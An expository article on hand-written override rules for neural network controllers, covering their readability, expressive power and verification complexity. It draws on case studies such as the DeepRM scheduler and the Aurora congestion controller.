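# Readability and Expressive Power in Rules That Override Neural Networks

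## What an override rule is and what is asked of it

An override rule pairs a condition on a neural network's input and output with a replacement output to use when the condition holds. Engineers attach such rules to networks that schedule work in data centres, set the sending rate of internet traffic or control robots. A network that performs very well on average can still produce a plainly wrong output in a situation its training did not prepare it for. The rules replace the network's output in cases that someone has identified as dangerous or absurd, and the network's own output is used in the rest. People write most of these rules by hand, though a machine can also propose them.

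Engineers want override rules to be simple enough for a person to read and check, and powerful enough to stop dangerous outputs. These aims sometimes conflict, because some dangerous situations are hard to describe in a few plain words.

### How a network arrives at a decision

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs are useful.

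In many neural networks, each number in the last layer is a score for one option. A classifier's options are labels, such as kinds of traffic sign, and the system reports the label with the highest score. A controller's options are actions. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) explains that controllers for computer networks usually have one output neuron per action and take the highest-scoring action once the system is in use. Pensieve, a controller for streaming video, works this way. Its inputs include the recent download speed and the amount of video waiting in the viewer's buffer, and it picks one of six picture qualities for the next segment. Other controllers output a quantity directly, such as a change in sending rate, and an override then replaces that number with another.

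Controllers of this kind usually learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward rather than a list of correct answers. The trained weights don't give a readable reason for any action. An engineer who finds a bad decision can retrain the network, but this may not remove the fault and may introduce others. The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and add an override rule.

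### The rule as a triple

*Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) defines an override rule as a triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩. P is a predicate, or true-or-false statement, about the network's input, and Q is a predicate about its output. If both are true, the system returns the replacement, α, regardless of the network's scores. Otherwise, it returns the network's own choice.

Katz's example uses a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. The input (1, 0) produces the scores (1, 0), so the network picks the first output. Suppose the designer wants the second output whenever x₁ is positive and x₂ is less than x₁. The rule is

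⟨ x₁ > 0 and x₂ < x₁, true, y₂ ⟩

The word "true" in the middle means that the rule places no condition on the scores. The input (1, 0) satisfies P, so the system now returns the second output. If the designer replaces "true" with y₂ > 10, the rule no longer fires on this input, because the second output's score is 0, and the system returns the network's original pick.

The output predicate, Q, lets a rule act as a veto. If Q is "the first output has the highest score", the rule acts only when the network is about to pick that output. With Q set to "true", the rule overrides the network across a whole region of inputs. In *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules*, Ashrov and Katz (2023) repeat the definition with a second toy network and note that adjusting P and Q produces many different rules.

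Researchers also use the word "rule" for a statement that describes a network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule as a statement that if an input meets one condition, the network's output meets another. Such a rule is correct only if it holds for every input. An override rule changes what the surrounding system does and does not describe the network.

Formal verification, which uses automated proof to check a system, connects the two ideas. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) describes a verification query as a network with an input property P and an output property Q. The verifier determines whether any input satisfies P and makes the network produce an output that satisfies Q. P and Q are also the first two parts of Katz's triple. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, an override rule with that P and Q would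 never fire, and the engineer can leave it out. Otherwise, any input the verifier finds is a concrete case in which the rule would fire.

### DeepRM and the job that did not exist

The scheduler DeepRM shows how override rules come about in practice. *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) introduced it to assign jobs to a cluster, a pool of computing resources that many users share. Its network receives a picture of how much processor time and memory is in use, the needs of up to ten waiting jobs (one per "slot"), and a count of any jobs queuing behind those ten. It can schedule the job in one of the slots or take a "void" action, which schedules nothing more for the moment.

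The DeepRM network performed well enough to be worth keeping. In a simulation where 30 percent more work arrived than the cluster could handle, jobs took on average 2.81 times their ideal duration under DeepRM, compared with 4.59 times under the best hand-designed method in the comparison. The network was small by the standards of the field, with 20 neurons in its hidden layer, but it still had 89,451 adjustable parameters. Mao and colleagues conceded that simple hand-made methods are often easier to explain, understand and verify.

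When fewer than ten jobs are waiting, some slots are empty, but the network still has an output for every slot. According to Katz, DeepRM's network sometimes assigned resources to a job that did not exist. DeepRM handled this with ordinary Python code that caught the bad choice and replaced it. The fix for slot 3, for example, could be written as a triple in which P is "slot 3 is empty", Q is "slot 3 has the highest score", and α is the void action.

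Kazak and colleagues also checked the released network against four requirements that any operator would find natural. It met only one, always scheduling a single large job when the cluster was idle. With half the resources free and five small jobs waiting, it did not always schedule one. With the cluster full and five jobs waiting, it did not always wait, whether the jobs were small or large. The verifier found the violations in a few seconds per query. These results concern the network by itself, and Kazak and colleagues warn that some of the systems they tested include "sanity checks" that override the network. Eliyahu and colleagues (2021) give the same warning about their later tests of learned controllers in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*. Designers of such systems were evidently already writing override rules, whether or not they called them that.

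Katz has three complaints about rules written as ordinary code. The first is that the code becomes hard to follow as checks accumulate.

The second problem is that precedence among the rules is unclear. Suppose one check makes the scheduler wait when all the processors are busy, and another makes it schedule any job that has waited for fifty steps. On some inputs, both apply. In plain code, the outcome then depends on which check comes last or how they are nested, and a reader has to trace the program to find out. Writing the checks as triples does not solve this by itself, because the definition only specifies what one rule does. Two rules with different replacements still need a convention for inputs on which both fire.

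The third complaint is that part of the system's logic is hidden, so someone who studies the network, or a description of it, gets an incomplete account of how the scheduler behaves. For example, the paper that introduced DeepRM does not describe the check for non-existent jobs. This also complicates verification. Eliyahu and colleagues note that their tool could in principle verify the network and overrides together, if someone formulates the override rules properly and includes them in the tool's input.

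### Four qualities that are easy to confuse

People who call a rule set "simple" or "powerful" can mean several different things. Comprehensibility is how accurately a person can tell what the rules will do from reading them. Expressive power is the range of behaviours that the rule language can state, however long the rules have to be. Succinctness is how briefly that language can state a given behaviour. Coverage is the share of the network's dangerous outputs that a particular rule set catches.

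Expressive power depends heavily on the vocabulary, the set of predicates from which a rule may be built. Rules whose predicates can only compare one input with a fixed number, as in "x₁ > 0", are very easy to read. But if the inputs can be any real numbers, no finite set of such rules can express the condition x₂ < x₁ from Katz's example, because its boundary is a diagonal line and each rule can only mark out a box with vertical and horizontal sides. Adding one predicate that compares two inputs solves this problem.

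A triple also cannot express a deadline such as "schedule every job within twenty steps" unless the input records how long jobs have waited, because a triple covers only one input and one output. Kazak and colleagues ran into the same limit in verification. To check such a deadline on DeepRM, they would have had to add the time since the last scheduling decision to the system's state.

A language may also be able to express a behaviour, but only at length. The DeepRM fix is one short sentence in English: if the chosen slot is empty, wait. This ties the output to the input, since which slot has to be empty depends on which slot the network chose. In Katz's triple, P tests only the input and Q tests only the output, so the fix takes ten triples, one per slot. No two of these can be merged. A triple that fired when slot 3 was the only empty slot and the network chose it, and likewise for slot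 4, would also fire when slot 3 was the only empty slot and the network chose slot 4, which holds a real job.

Those ten triples all follow the same pattern, so few readers would find them harder to understand than the one sentence. Conversely, a rule that fires when 0.37x₁ − 1.2x₂ + 0.08x₇ exceeds 0.4 fits on one line, but hardly anyone could say in which situations it will act. Length is therefore a doubtful measure of comprehensibility, although much of the literature uses it as one. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) criticises this habit and cites Michael Pazzani's objection from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to comprehend.

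Readability and expressive power can be measured separately. *RuleCNL* (2014), which presents a restricted form of English for writing business rules, reports both how many of about fifty real company rules the language could formalise and how well users understood the results. Two business experts said they understood 90 percent of the formalised rules, and two users with a technical background said they understood all of them. This is weak evidence of comprehension, because only four people took part and they judged their own understanding. A stricter test would have readers predict what the rules do.

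Rules can have complete coverage and still be almost impossible to understand. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) backs up neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance with a lookup table, a stored list of inputs and their correct outputs. The combined system is guaranteed to be correct at every point of a grid laid over the possible inputs. Each entry works like an override rule whose condition is "the input is exactly this one". A person can read any single entry, but reading thousands of them gives little idea of how the aircraft will behave. A table can also express any behaviour on a finite grid, so it has full expressive power and full coverage but almost no succinctness.

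At the other extreme, the version of Katz's rule with y₂ > 10 is short and clear but has no effect on the input (1, 0). If that is the dangerous input, the rule's coverage is zero.

Coverage has to be read together with false overrides, the cases in which a rule replaces an output that was acceptable. The rule "always wait" would stop DeepRM from ever assigning resources to a non-existent job, but it would also stop it from running any real ones. False overrides can be hard to foresee. Mao and colleagues found that in 23.4 percent of time steps under heavy load, DeepRM held back a job that would have fitted. Almost all of these were large jobs, and holding them back kept room for small ones about to arrive, which is a large part of why the network beat the hand-designed methods. The rule "if a waiting job fits, schedule it" would have removed that advantage, even though it sounds safe.

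Measuring either coverage or false overrides requires knowing which outputs are dangerous. This is obvious for an empty slot but not for most states of a learned controller, because, as Zangooei and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning has no predefined correct action for each state. If the list of dangerous outputs is wrong or incomplete, the coverage figure will be unreliable too.

### The claim to be tested

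To address the trouble with Python checks, Katz wrote override rules as scenarios, small programs that each describe one wanted or forbidden behaviour. In *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Scenario-Based Guard Rules*, Katz (2021) claims that this makes the rules "more comprehensible to humans" while keeping them powerful and expressive enough to increase the safety of the whole system. Ashrov and Katz later made the much stronger claim that such rules are "simple, extensible, and powerful enough" to ensure the network's safety, rather than only increase it.

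The two parts of the claim need different evidence. Only tests on readers can settle whether scenarios are more comprehensible than Python. The part about safety depends on how much safety is required. A single rule that stops one bad output and never fires wrongly already makes a system safer, so the weaker version of the claim is easy to satisfy, and DeepRM's check for empty slots may well satisfy it. It is harder to establish how many of a network's dangerous outputs a rule set can catch, with few false overrides, before a person can no longer read it and say correctly what it will do.

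## What theory says about short rules

For some behaviours, mathematicians have proved how long the shortest statement must be in a given rule language. These proofs are only about length and do not show how easy a statement is to understand.

### Rules without memory

Suppose a controller has ten warning signs, each either on or off, and an engineer wants to override the network when at least three are on. In a rule language that supports counting, the condition takes one line, "at least 3 of these 10". Many rule languages allow only and-clauses, such as "signs 1, 4 and 7 are on", joined by "or", so that the override fires when any clause holds. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, or DNF. The condition takes 120 clauses in DNF, one for each way of choosing three signs from ten.

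No list of clauses for this override can have fewer than 120. When only signs 1, 2 and 3 are on, some clause must hold, and it cannot require any of the other seven signs to be on. It must require all three, because if it left out sign 3, for example, it would still hold after sign 3 went off, and the override would fire with only two signs on. The same reasoning applies to each of the 120 triples, so each needs its own clause. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, use an argument of this kind and give majority voting as an example of a condition that expands into every and-clause of the right size.

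Swapping "and" and "or" helps a little. At least three signs are on exactly when every group of eight signs contains one that is on, so the condition can be written as 45 or-clauses of eight signs each. Both lists can express the same condition as the one-line version, so they differ from it only in length. *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* describes the general pattern that some programs have to get longer when programmers move to a more restricted version of a language.

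Rules that count conditions appeared early in research on extracting rules from neural networks. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer built their rules from n-of-m expressions, which are true when at least n of m listed conditions are true. Such an expression is an "or" when n = 1 and an "and" when n = m. This form suits neural networks because a neuron with roughly equal weights counts its active inputs.

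One of their networks recognised promoters, stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The rule they extracted from it requires at least 5 of 13 letters to be in their expected places, which would take 1,287 lines to write as a list of and-clauses. It classified 87.6 percent of unseen cases correctly, compared with 94.2 percent for the network. An older method by Towell and Shavlik had reached 93 to 96 percent on the same task, but with five rules that each added up counts multiplied by weights such as 5.0, 3.1 and −1.5. Alexander and Mozer objected that people may find such expressions hard to interpret and reason about. That is plausible, but they did not test it on readers, nor did they test their own claim that n-of-m rules are easy to understand. Extraction did not reduce accuracy on another task, guessing a politician's party from votes in Congress, where the rule scored 95.9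 percent and the network 95.7.

Some conditions require much longer and/or lists than "at least 3 of 10". The standard example is parity, where the override fires when an odd number of the ten signs are on. *Separating Circuits* (2021) shows that parity on n signs takes exactly 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses, each containing every sign. For ten signs, that is 512 clauses of ten conditions, whether the list is an "or" of and-clauses or an "and" of or-clauses. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (2022) explains that this is because changing any one sign changes the answer. A clause that left out a sign would treat two situations with opposite answers alike. Each clause can therefore describe only one of the 1,024 possible combinations, and half of these have an odd number of signs on.

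Few safety requirements involve the parity of ten signs, though "the two sensors disagree" is parity for two. The example is useful mainly because it shows which additions to a language help. Adding a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or" is not enough to keep a parity rule short. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of Johan Håstad's theorem from the 1980s that, with d layers, the size must grow at least as fast as an exponential of n^(1/(d−1)), up to a constant in the exponent.

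Naming intermediate results makes the rule much shorter. An engineer can define a first quantity as "signs 1 and 2 differ", a second as "the first quantity and sign 3 differ", and so on. Nine such definitions, of two and-clauses each, replace the 512 clauses. With counting, the engineer can state the condition directly as "exactly 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 of the 10".

Cooper and colleagues found a condition that keeps and/or lists short. A set of signs explains a decision if fixing those signs settles the outcome, whatever the values of the others. If k signs are always enough to explain the decision, both when the rule fires and when it does not, the list needs at most kᵏ clauses, however many signs there are in total. The limit is 4 clauses for k = 2 and 27 for k = 3.

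The bound cannot be lowered. For example, suppose nine sensors are split into three groups of three, and a rule fires when every group contains at least one alarm. Three alarms, one from each group, are enough to explain why the rule fired, and one silent group is enough to explain why it did not. The rule still needs 27 clauses when written as an OR of and-clauses, but only three, one per group, when written as an AND of or-clauses.

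"At least 3 of 10" meets the condition for small k only when the rule fires. Three signs that are on explain why it fired, but explaining why it did not fire takes eight signs that are off. This matters for override rules because an engineer investigating an accident will often want to know why no override occurred. Cooper and colleagues define an interpretable rule set as one whose decisions have short explanations. This definition is more careful than one based on total length, but it still rests on an assumption about what people find easy.

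### Rules with memory

Parity becomes simple if the signs arrive one at a time. A program can keep one flag, flip it whenever a sign is on, and read it at the end, so it needs only two states. With memory, a rule can also state deadlines, which a triple alone cannot do. Katz's scenarios have this kind of memory.

A scenario runs until it reaches a point where it must coordinate with the others. There it declares which events it requests, which it waits for without requesting, and which it blocks. *BPjs* (2018) describes a central mechanism that collects these declarations and selects one event that at least one scenario requests and none blocks. Every scenario that requested or waited for this event then moves on to its next point, and the rest stay where they are. An example scenario in *BPjs* prevents an air conditioner from switching on within a minute of switching off. It waits for the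 "off" event and then blocks the "on" event while it counts 60 one-second ticks.

*On the Succinctness of Idioms for Concurrent Programming* (Harel, Katz and colleagues, 2015) compares the size of such programs with that of a single sequential automaton that produces the same sequences of events. An automaton is a diagram of states with arrows that show which event leads from one state to another. The paper represents each scenario as an automaton and measures a program's size as the total number of states and arrows in its scenarios. For some behaviours the scenarios are exponentially smaller than the single automaton, and the difference is never more than exponential.

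### Counting to 23 with three loops

The proof relies on counting. Suppose a system should produce exactly 23 ticks and then sound an alarm forever. A sequential automaton needs a chain of 24 states, because it has to distinguish every number of ticks from 0 to 23.

Three small scenarios, loops of 2, 3 and 5 states, can produce the same behavior. Each loop's states are numbered from 0, and the loop advances one state per tick. Dividing 23 by 2, 3 and 5 leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 3, so the designer marks state 1 in the first loop, state 2 in the second and state 3 in the third. In its marked state, a loop requests the alarm and blocks nothing. In any other state, it requests a tick and blocks the alarm.

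| Ticks so far | Loop of 2 (marked: 1) | Loop of 3 (marked: 2) | Loop of 5 (marked: 3) | Loops blocking the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all three |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 and 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 17 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 23 | 1 | 2 | 3 | none |

The alarm can sound only when all three loops are in their marked states. By the Chinese remainder theorem, exactly one number from 1 to 30 (2 × 3 × 5) leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 3 when divided by 2, 3 and 5, and that number is 23. After 23 ticks, no loop requests another tick, so the alarm is the only event left. It does not move any loop out of its marked state, so it repeats forever.

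The loops have 10 states in total, while the chain has 24. The saving grows quickly with the number being counted to. Counting to a million takes eight loops, whose lengths are the first eight primes and add up to 77 states, while the chain needs 1,000,001. In general, the number of states grows in proportion to n for the chain and roughly in proportion to (log n)² · log log n for the loops.

### What each idiom contributes

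Harel and colleagues offer the intuition that requesting expresses "or" and blocking expresses "and". An event needs only one request, but it can occur only if no scenario blocks it. The counter depends on the "and" because a single loop in the wrong state can block the alarm.

The need for waiting is easier to overlook. After one tick, the loop of two is in its marked state and requests the alarm, but the other loops block the alarm and request another tick. The loop of two must advance on that tick even though it did not request it. Otherwise it would stay in its marked state and its count would be wrong.

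Harel and colleagues then removed the idioms one at a time and proved that each removal can cost an exponential increase in size:

- Without requesting, any unblocked event can occur. The costly behaviour is one that permits an alarm whenever the number of ticks so far is divisible by at least one of several primes. With requests, any one loop can make the alarm possible by itself.
- Without waiting, the costly behaviour is the counter. Some scenario then needs about n states.
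- Without blocking, the costly behaviour is one that permits an alarm only at every Nth step, where N is the product of several primes. All the loops have to agree, and no scenario can veto the others.

Even with one idiom missing, scenarios can be exponentially shorter than a sequential automaton. The idioms also differ in strength. Scenarios that use waiting and blocking can be translated into ones that use requesting and blocking with a moderate increase in length, but the reverse translation can make them exponentially longer.

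These theorems are about worst cases. Their proofs use behaviours that involve counting with several primes at once, which safety engineers don't normally ask for. The theorems show that each idiom can make rules much shorter, but not how much it would shorten an ordinary set of override rules.

### Short but hard to read

The three loops are short, but they do not obviously count to 23. A reader would have to notice the remainders, know or rediscover the theorem, and solve for the number. With the longer chain, a reader only has to count the states.

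Changing the loops is also harder than reading them. To count to 24, an engineer adds one state to the chain but has to move the marks in all three loops, to 0, 0 and 4. If someone marks state 2 instead of state 3 in the loop of five, the alarm sounds after 17 ticks instead of 23. Counting to 31 also requires a fourth loop, because 31 and 1 both leave remainders of 1, 1 and 1, so with only three loops the alarm would sound after the first tick.

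Harel and colleagues motivate their work partly by linking succinctness in software to reliability and ease of maintenance. That link may hold for many programs, but it does not hold for their main example. The air-conditioner scenario, which simply counts to 60, is a better model for a rule that people have to check.

Scenarios can be readable whatever their length, because a reader can compare each one with the written requirement it came from. According to *Context-Oriented Behavioral Programming* (2020), each scenario normally corresponds to one requirement, such as "stop moving" or "turn to target". The three loops can't be compared this way because "be in state 3 of 5" was never a requirement.

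### The price of encapsulation

Scenarios communicate only through events, so one scenario cannot look up another's state. Programmers call this restriction encapsulation. Harel and colleagues compared scenarios with cooperating automata, a more permissive model in which a transition between states can depend on the current states of all the other components.

With that freedom, components can count in binary. Five of them, each holding one digit, can count to 23. Each component reads the lower digits and changes its own digit from 0 to 1 when they are all 1.

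The extra power appears in a slightly different task, where the first n events can be any mixture of two kinds, A and B, and every later event must be A. Cooperating automata need a size of only about (log n)² for this task, but at least one of the scenarios must have about n states, which makes the scenarios exponentially larger.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose every scenario has fewer than n states, and let the system produce n − 1 events of kind A. Each scenario must then have visited some state twice and entered a cycle. After as many further A events as the product of all the cycle lengths, every scenario is back in the same state, so the system still permits a B, although far more than n events have passed. The scenarios cannot prevent this by signalling to each other, because the events are the only signals and the task does not restrict them. In the count to 23, by contrast,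 the first alarm marks the end of the count. With such a marker, scenarios are almost as succinct as cooperating automata.

The shorter description is harder to understand one component at a time. A component that holds the fifth binary digit makes sense only together with the other four, and a change to any of them can alter its behaviour. By contrast, a scenario's own text contains all its requests, waits and blocks.

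Even so, reading one scenario alone gives only partial knowledge of the system. While a scenario blocks an event, that event cannot happen, whatever the other scenarios do. A requested event may not happen, because another scenario may block it or the mechanism may choose a different one. Scenarios are therefore better suited to safety rules that forbid an action than to rules that require one. Several prohibitions together can also cause a deadlock, in which the system has no permitted output.

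### Checking whether rules hold

An engineer with a short, readable rule set still needs to know whether it works. Suppose she wants to prove that the overrides catch every dangerous output in some region of inputs. If the overrides test only the input, this is equivalent to proving one rule about the network, that its output is safe for every input in the region that meets no override condition.

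*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* shows that checking such a rule is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, whose neurons apply max(0, x). This holds for conditions that compare single numbers with fixed limits, conditions on weighted sums, and "M of N" conditions, which count how many others hold. One input that breaks a rule is enough to show that the rule is false, and checking that input is quick. Every known method for confirming a true rule can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

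The difficulty comes from the zero in max(0, x), which makes each neuron either active or inactive. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is a linear function, and a computer can quickly check for a violation by solving a system of linear inequalities. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. DeepRM's 20 hidden neurons allow about a million, which may help explain why Kazak and colleagues needed only seconds per query. For 300 neurons, the maximum is a 91-digit number.

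*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the resulting choice between complete and incomplete verifiers. A complete verifier always reaches an answer but may need exponential time. An incomplete verifier is faster because it approximates, but it sometimes fails to prove a true rule.

This worst case applies even to simple rules. The hardness proof encodes a logic puzzle in the network and uses the rule that if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output stays below 1. The problem stays in the same complexity class when rules can include weighted sums or counting, so in theory an engineer can write "at least 3 of 10" without making verification fundamentally harder.

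Existing tools may still force the engineer to expand a short rule into its clauses. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) reports that VNN-LIB, the standard input language for network verifiers, restricts a specification to linear constraints that must all hold together. An engineer who wants to check a rule about "at least 3 of 10" signs would then have to run 120 queries, one for the clause covering each triple of signs.

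### Consistent and exhaustive rule sets

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* also examines rule sets independently of any particular network. A set is consistent if some network could obey all of its rules, and exhaustive if the rules leave at most one possible output for every input. Even when each condition only compares a single number with a limit, deciding either property is co-NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as checking a single rule.

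The proof that checking consistency is hard uses conditions that mix "and" and "or" freely. If every condition instead consists of linear comparisons joined only by "and", a computer can quickly check every pair of rules with different replacements to see whether both ever fire on the same input. Finding gaps remains hard, because deciding whether a list of such conditions covers every possible input is co-NP-complete. Engineers can therefore expect more help with detecting conflicts between rules than with proving that the rules cover every input.

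A further theorem shows that a finite set of these rules can be both consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network only if the network computes a constant function. The proof takes a small box of inputs on which the output varies and on which each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. It then shifts the inputs slightly within the box before they reach the network. The new function differs from the old one but produces only outputs that the rules allow there, so both functions satisfy the rules.

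This problem affects rules meant to replace a network that outputs a number, such as a sending rate. It does not apply in the same way to networks that choose from a list of actions, because a rule can name the exact choice for a whole region. It is also less of a problem for override rules, which only have to exclude dangerous outputs and can leave the rest to the network.

### The cost of richer languages

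More expressive rule languages sometimes make checking harder, but not always. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) studies networks that run with limited numerical precision, as all networks on real computers do. It compares verification queries written with linear conditions to queries written with bit-vector conditions, which can refer to individual binary digits and express non-linear relationships.

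If the network is already stored at a fixed precision, deciding whether any input satisfies the query is NP-complete in both languages, and proving that none does is co-NP-complete. If the precision is a separate setting, given to the checker as a number, the first problem remains NP-complete for linear conditions but becomes PSPACE-hard for the richer bit-vector conditions. Experts believe PSPACE-hard problems are considerably harder than NP-complete ones. Earlier work had suggested that limited precision caused this increase, but Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specification language.

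Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, presents a still richer language that includes "for every" and "there exists" and allows several networks in one formula. It can express that two networks always choose the same action, or that a decision does not depend on a person's gender. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can still decide every such formula, though not necessarily in a reasonable time. For recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next, Bollig reports that the emptiness problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every such network whether it accepts any input sequence.

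Memory in the rules is less drastic, because each scenario has only finitely many states. But a verifier may have to consider combinations of states across all scenarios, and there can be far more of these than there are states in the program. The three loops that count to 23 pass through 24 combinations, as many as there are states in the chain. The eight loops that count to a million have 77 states in total but pass through 1,000,001 combinations, so the shorter program doesn't reduce the work for a verifier that checks combinations one by one.

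## Case studies of readable rules on four neural controllers

Katz wrote override rules as scenarios for DeepRM, a learned job scheduler, and Custard, a learned controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Ashrov and Katz later did the same for Aurora, which also controls sending rates, and for a network that steers a small wheeled robot called TurtleBot. Some rules were easy to write in the scenario language, but others needed an awkward workaround until Ashrov and Katz extended the language.

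### The network as one scenario among others

Scenarios affect each other only through events, so Katz makes the network a scenario too. Every possible input and output becomes an event, and each decision then goes through these steps:

1. A sensor scenario requests an event that carries the current input.
2. The network scenario and the rule scenarios, which were all waiting for this event, move on.
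3. The network scenario requests every output at once. Each rule scenario checks the input and blocks the outputs it forbids.
4. The central mechanism runs the real network and selects the highest-scoring output that no scenario blocks.
5. An actuator scenario carries out the selected output, and the other scenarios go back to waiting for the next input.

Requesting every output, even though the network picks only one, allows a rule to remove the network's first choice and still leave others. It also allows an engineer to analyse the scenarios without the network, since the engineer needs to know only that some output follows each input.

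Ashrov and Katz add two conventions. Rules may wait for an input but never block it, and only the network scenario may request outputs. A rule can therefore only narrow the network's options, and to force one output it has to block all the others. Katz's toy rule becomes a scenario that waits for an input and, if x₁ is positive and x₂ is less than x₁, blocks the first output until the second has occurred.

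A triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩ specifies the replacement output, while a blocking scenario only forbids an output and lets the network's ranking determine the replacement. The result is the same if the network has only two outputs. If it has more, the system may use the network's second-ranked output, and the engineer knows only that no rule forbids it.

### Empty slots and repeated rounds

The DeepRM scenario prevents the controller from scheduling a job that does not exist. Whenever an input arrives, the scenario loops through the job slots and blocks the output for each empty one. It never blocks "pass", the action that schedules nothing. This single loop replaces the ten separate triples that the same fix would otherwise need.

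The scenario can also lead to a different action than the triples. Suppose only slots 1 and 2 hold jobs, and the network ranks slot 3 first, slot 1 second and "pass" third. A triple that replaces the bad choice with "pass" makes the scheduler wait. The scenario blocks slot 3, so the scheduler runs the job in slot 1. This seems closer to what the network learned, since it ranked that job above waiting.

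The scenario always leaves "pass" available, so it can never halt the scheduler by itself. Not every sensible rule has this property, since a rule that forces the scheduler to run a job after a long wait has to block "pass" along with every other slot.

The Custard scenario needs memory, which triples lack, because it forces a change after ten identical rounds in a row. The scenario is short, and a reader can see at once when it will act, but judging whether the change is needed is harder. If the connection is steady and the current rate is right, ten identical rounds are a good sign, and the forced change is a false override. How often that would happen depends on the connections Custard runs on, so a reader cannot learn it from the code.

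A longer version of Katz's work, published in 2021, adds another case study and extends the method to recurrent networks.

### When the rules leave nothing to choose

Two reasonable rules can together forbid everything. Katz illustrates this with a network that has two outputs, y₁ and y₂. A forcing rule demands y₂ on certain inputs by blocking y₁. A repetition rule blocks y₂ once the system has used it three times in a row. Suppose that four inputs of the kind covered by the forcing rule arrive one after another:

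| Round | Uses of y₂ in a row so far | Blocked outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | y₁ | y₂ |
| 2 | 1 | y₁ | y₂ |
| 3 | 2 | y₁ | y₂ |
| 4 | 3 | y₁ and y₂ | deadlock |

In the fourth round, the network still requests both outputs, but the mechanism may not select either. Ashrov and Katz specify that the program then terminates. That may be acceptable for a job scheduler that someone can restart, but is a poor outcome for a moving robot.

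Neither rule looks faulty on its own, and a short test run would probably miss the problem. Automatic checking finds it by exploring the combinations of states that the scenarios can reach. There are at most eight here, because the forcing rule is either waiting or blocking and the repetition rule has a count from 0 to 3. The checker looks for a reachable combination in which the network requests its outputs and the rules block them all. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of events that leads there, in this case three rounds of y₂ followed by another input of the same kind.

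The checker does not need the network's weights, because it considers every output that the rules permit. If it finds no deadlock, the rules cannot cause one with any network that has the same outputs. It may, however, raise a false alarm by reporting a path that the real network would never take. In Katz's example, the forcing rule leaves the network only y₂, so the deadlock is real if the environment can supply four such inputs in a row.

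The engineer still has to decide which rule should take priority. One fix is to suspend the repetition rule on inputs that the forcing rule covers, but the repetition rule then has to include the forcing rule's condition. Anyone who later changes that condition has to change it in both rules.

This design at least makes clashes between rules visible. For example, two of the DeepRM checks, one for busy processors and one for jobs that have waited fifty steps, give different results in Python depending on their order. When they are written as blocking scenarios, they together forbid every output, and a checker can report the conflict before the scheduler goes into use.

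### Halving Aurora's sending rate

Aurora's network picks a sending rate at the start of each short time interval. At the end of the interval, it receives statistics on the connection's performance, which it uses to pick the next rate. Ashrov and Katz first connected the network to a scenario program without adding any rules. This took considerable technical work, and the combined system performed as well as the original.

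They then tried to add a behaviour Aurora's designers had not trained it for. In "scavenger" mode, a sender gives up bandwidth when other traffic needs it and takes it back when that traffic subsides. One scenario monitored the connection and signalled when to yield. Another was supposed to lower the sending rate, either immediately to a fixed low value or gradually.

Blocking can express the drop to a fixed value, because the scenario can block every other rate, but it cannot express "halve whatever rate the network chose". That rule would have to block everything except 40 if the network chose 80, and everything except 30 if it chose 60. Scenarios declare their blocks before the mechanism selects an output, so the rate to be halved is not yet available. The rule could halve the rate from the previous interval instead, but the network may have just chosen a different one.

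Making a blocking rule longer does not remove this limit on what blocking can express. Triples have a similar problem because each one specifies a single fixed replacement. Halving the rate would take infinitely many triples, one for every possible rate. In Python, the rule is a single line that divides the rate by two.

Ashrov and Katz got around the problem with a "proxy" event. The network's choice no longer went straight to the simulator. The yielding scenario waited for it, changed the number if necessary, and requested a new event with the result. Every scenario that had been waiting for the network's choice had to wait for the new event instead.

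Returning to full speed required another rule. If this rule had used the same proxy event as the yielding rule, the two could have requested contradictory rates at the same moment. Ashrov and Katz therefore gave the new rule its own proxy event and made it block the earlier one, so that speeding up took precedence over yielding. They also had to edit the scenarios that used the earlier proxy to respond to the new one too.

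By then the scenarios had lost much of their independence. Adding a rule meant renaming events and editing existing scenarios, which scenario-based modeling is supposed to make unnecessary. The proxy scenario also had to run in every interval, even when it had nothing to change, because the system could not operate without it. Ashrov and Katz list these drawbacks and add that it is unclear how the workaround would support several such rules.

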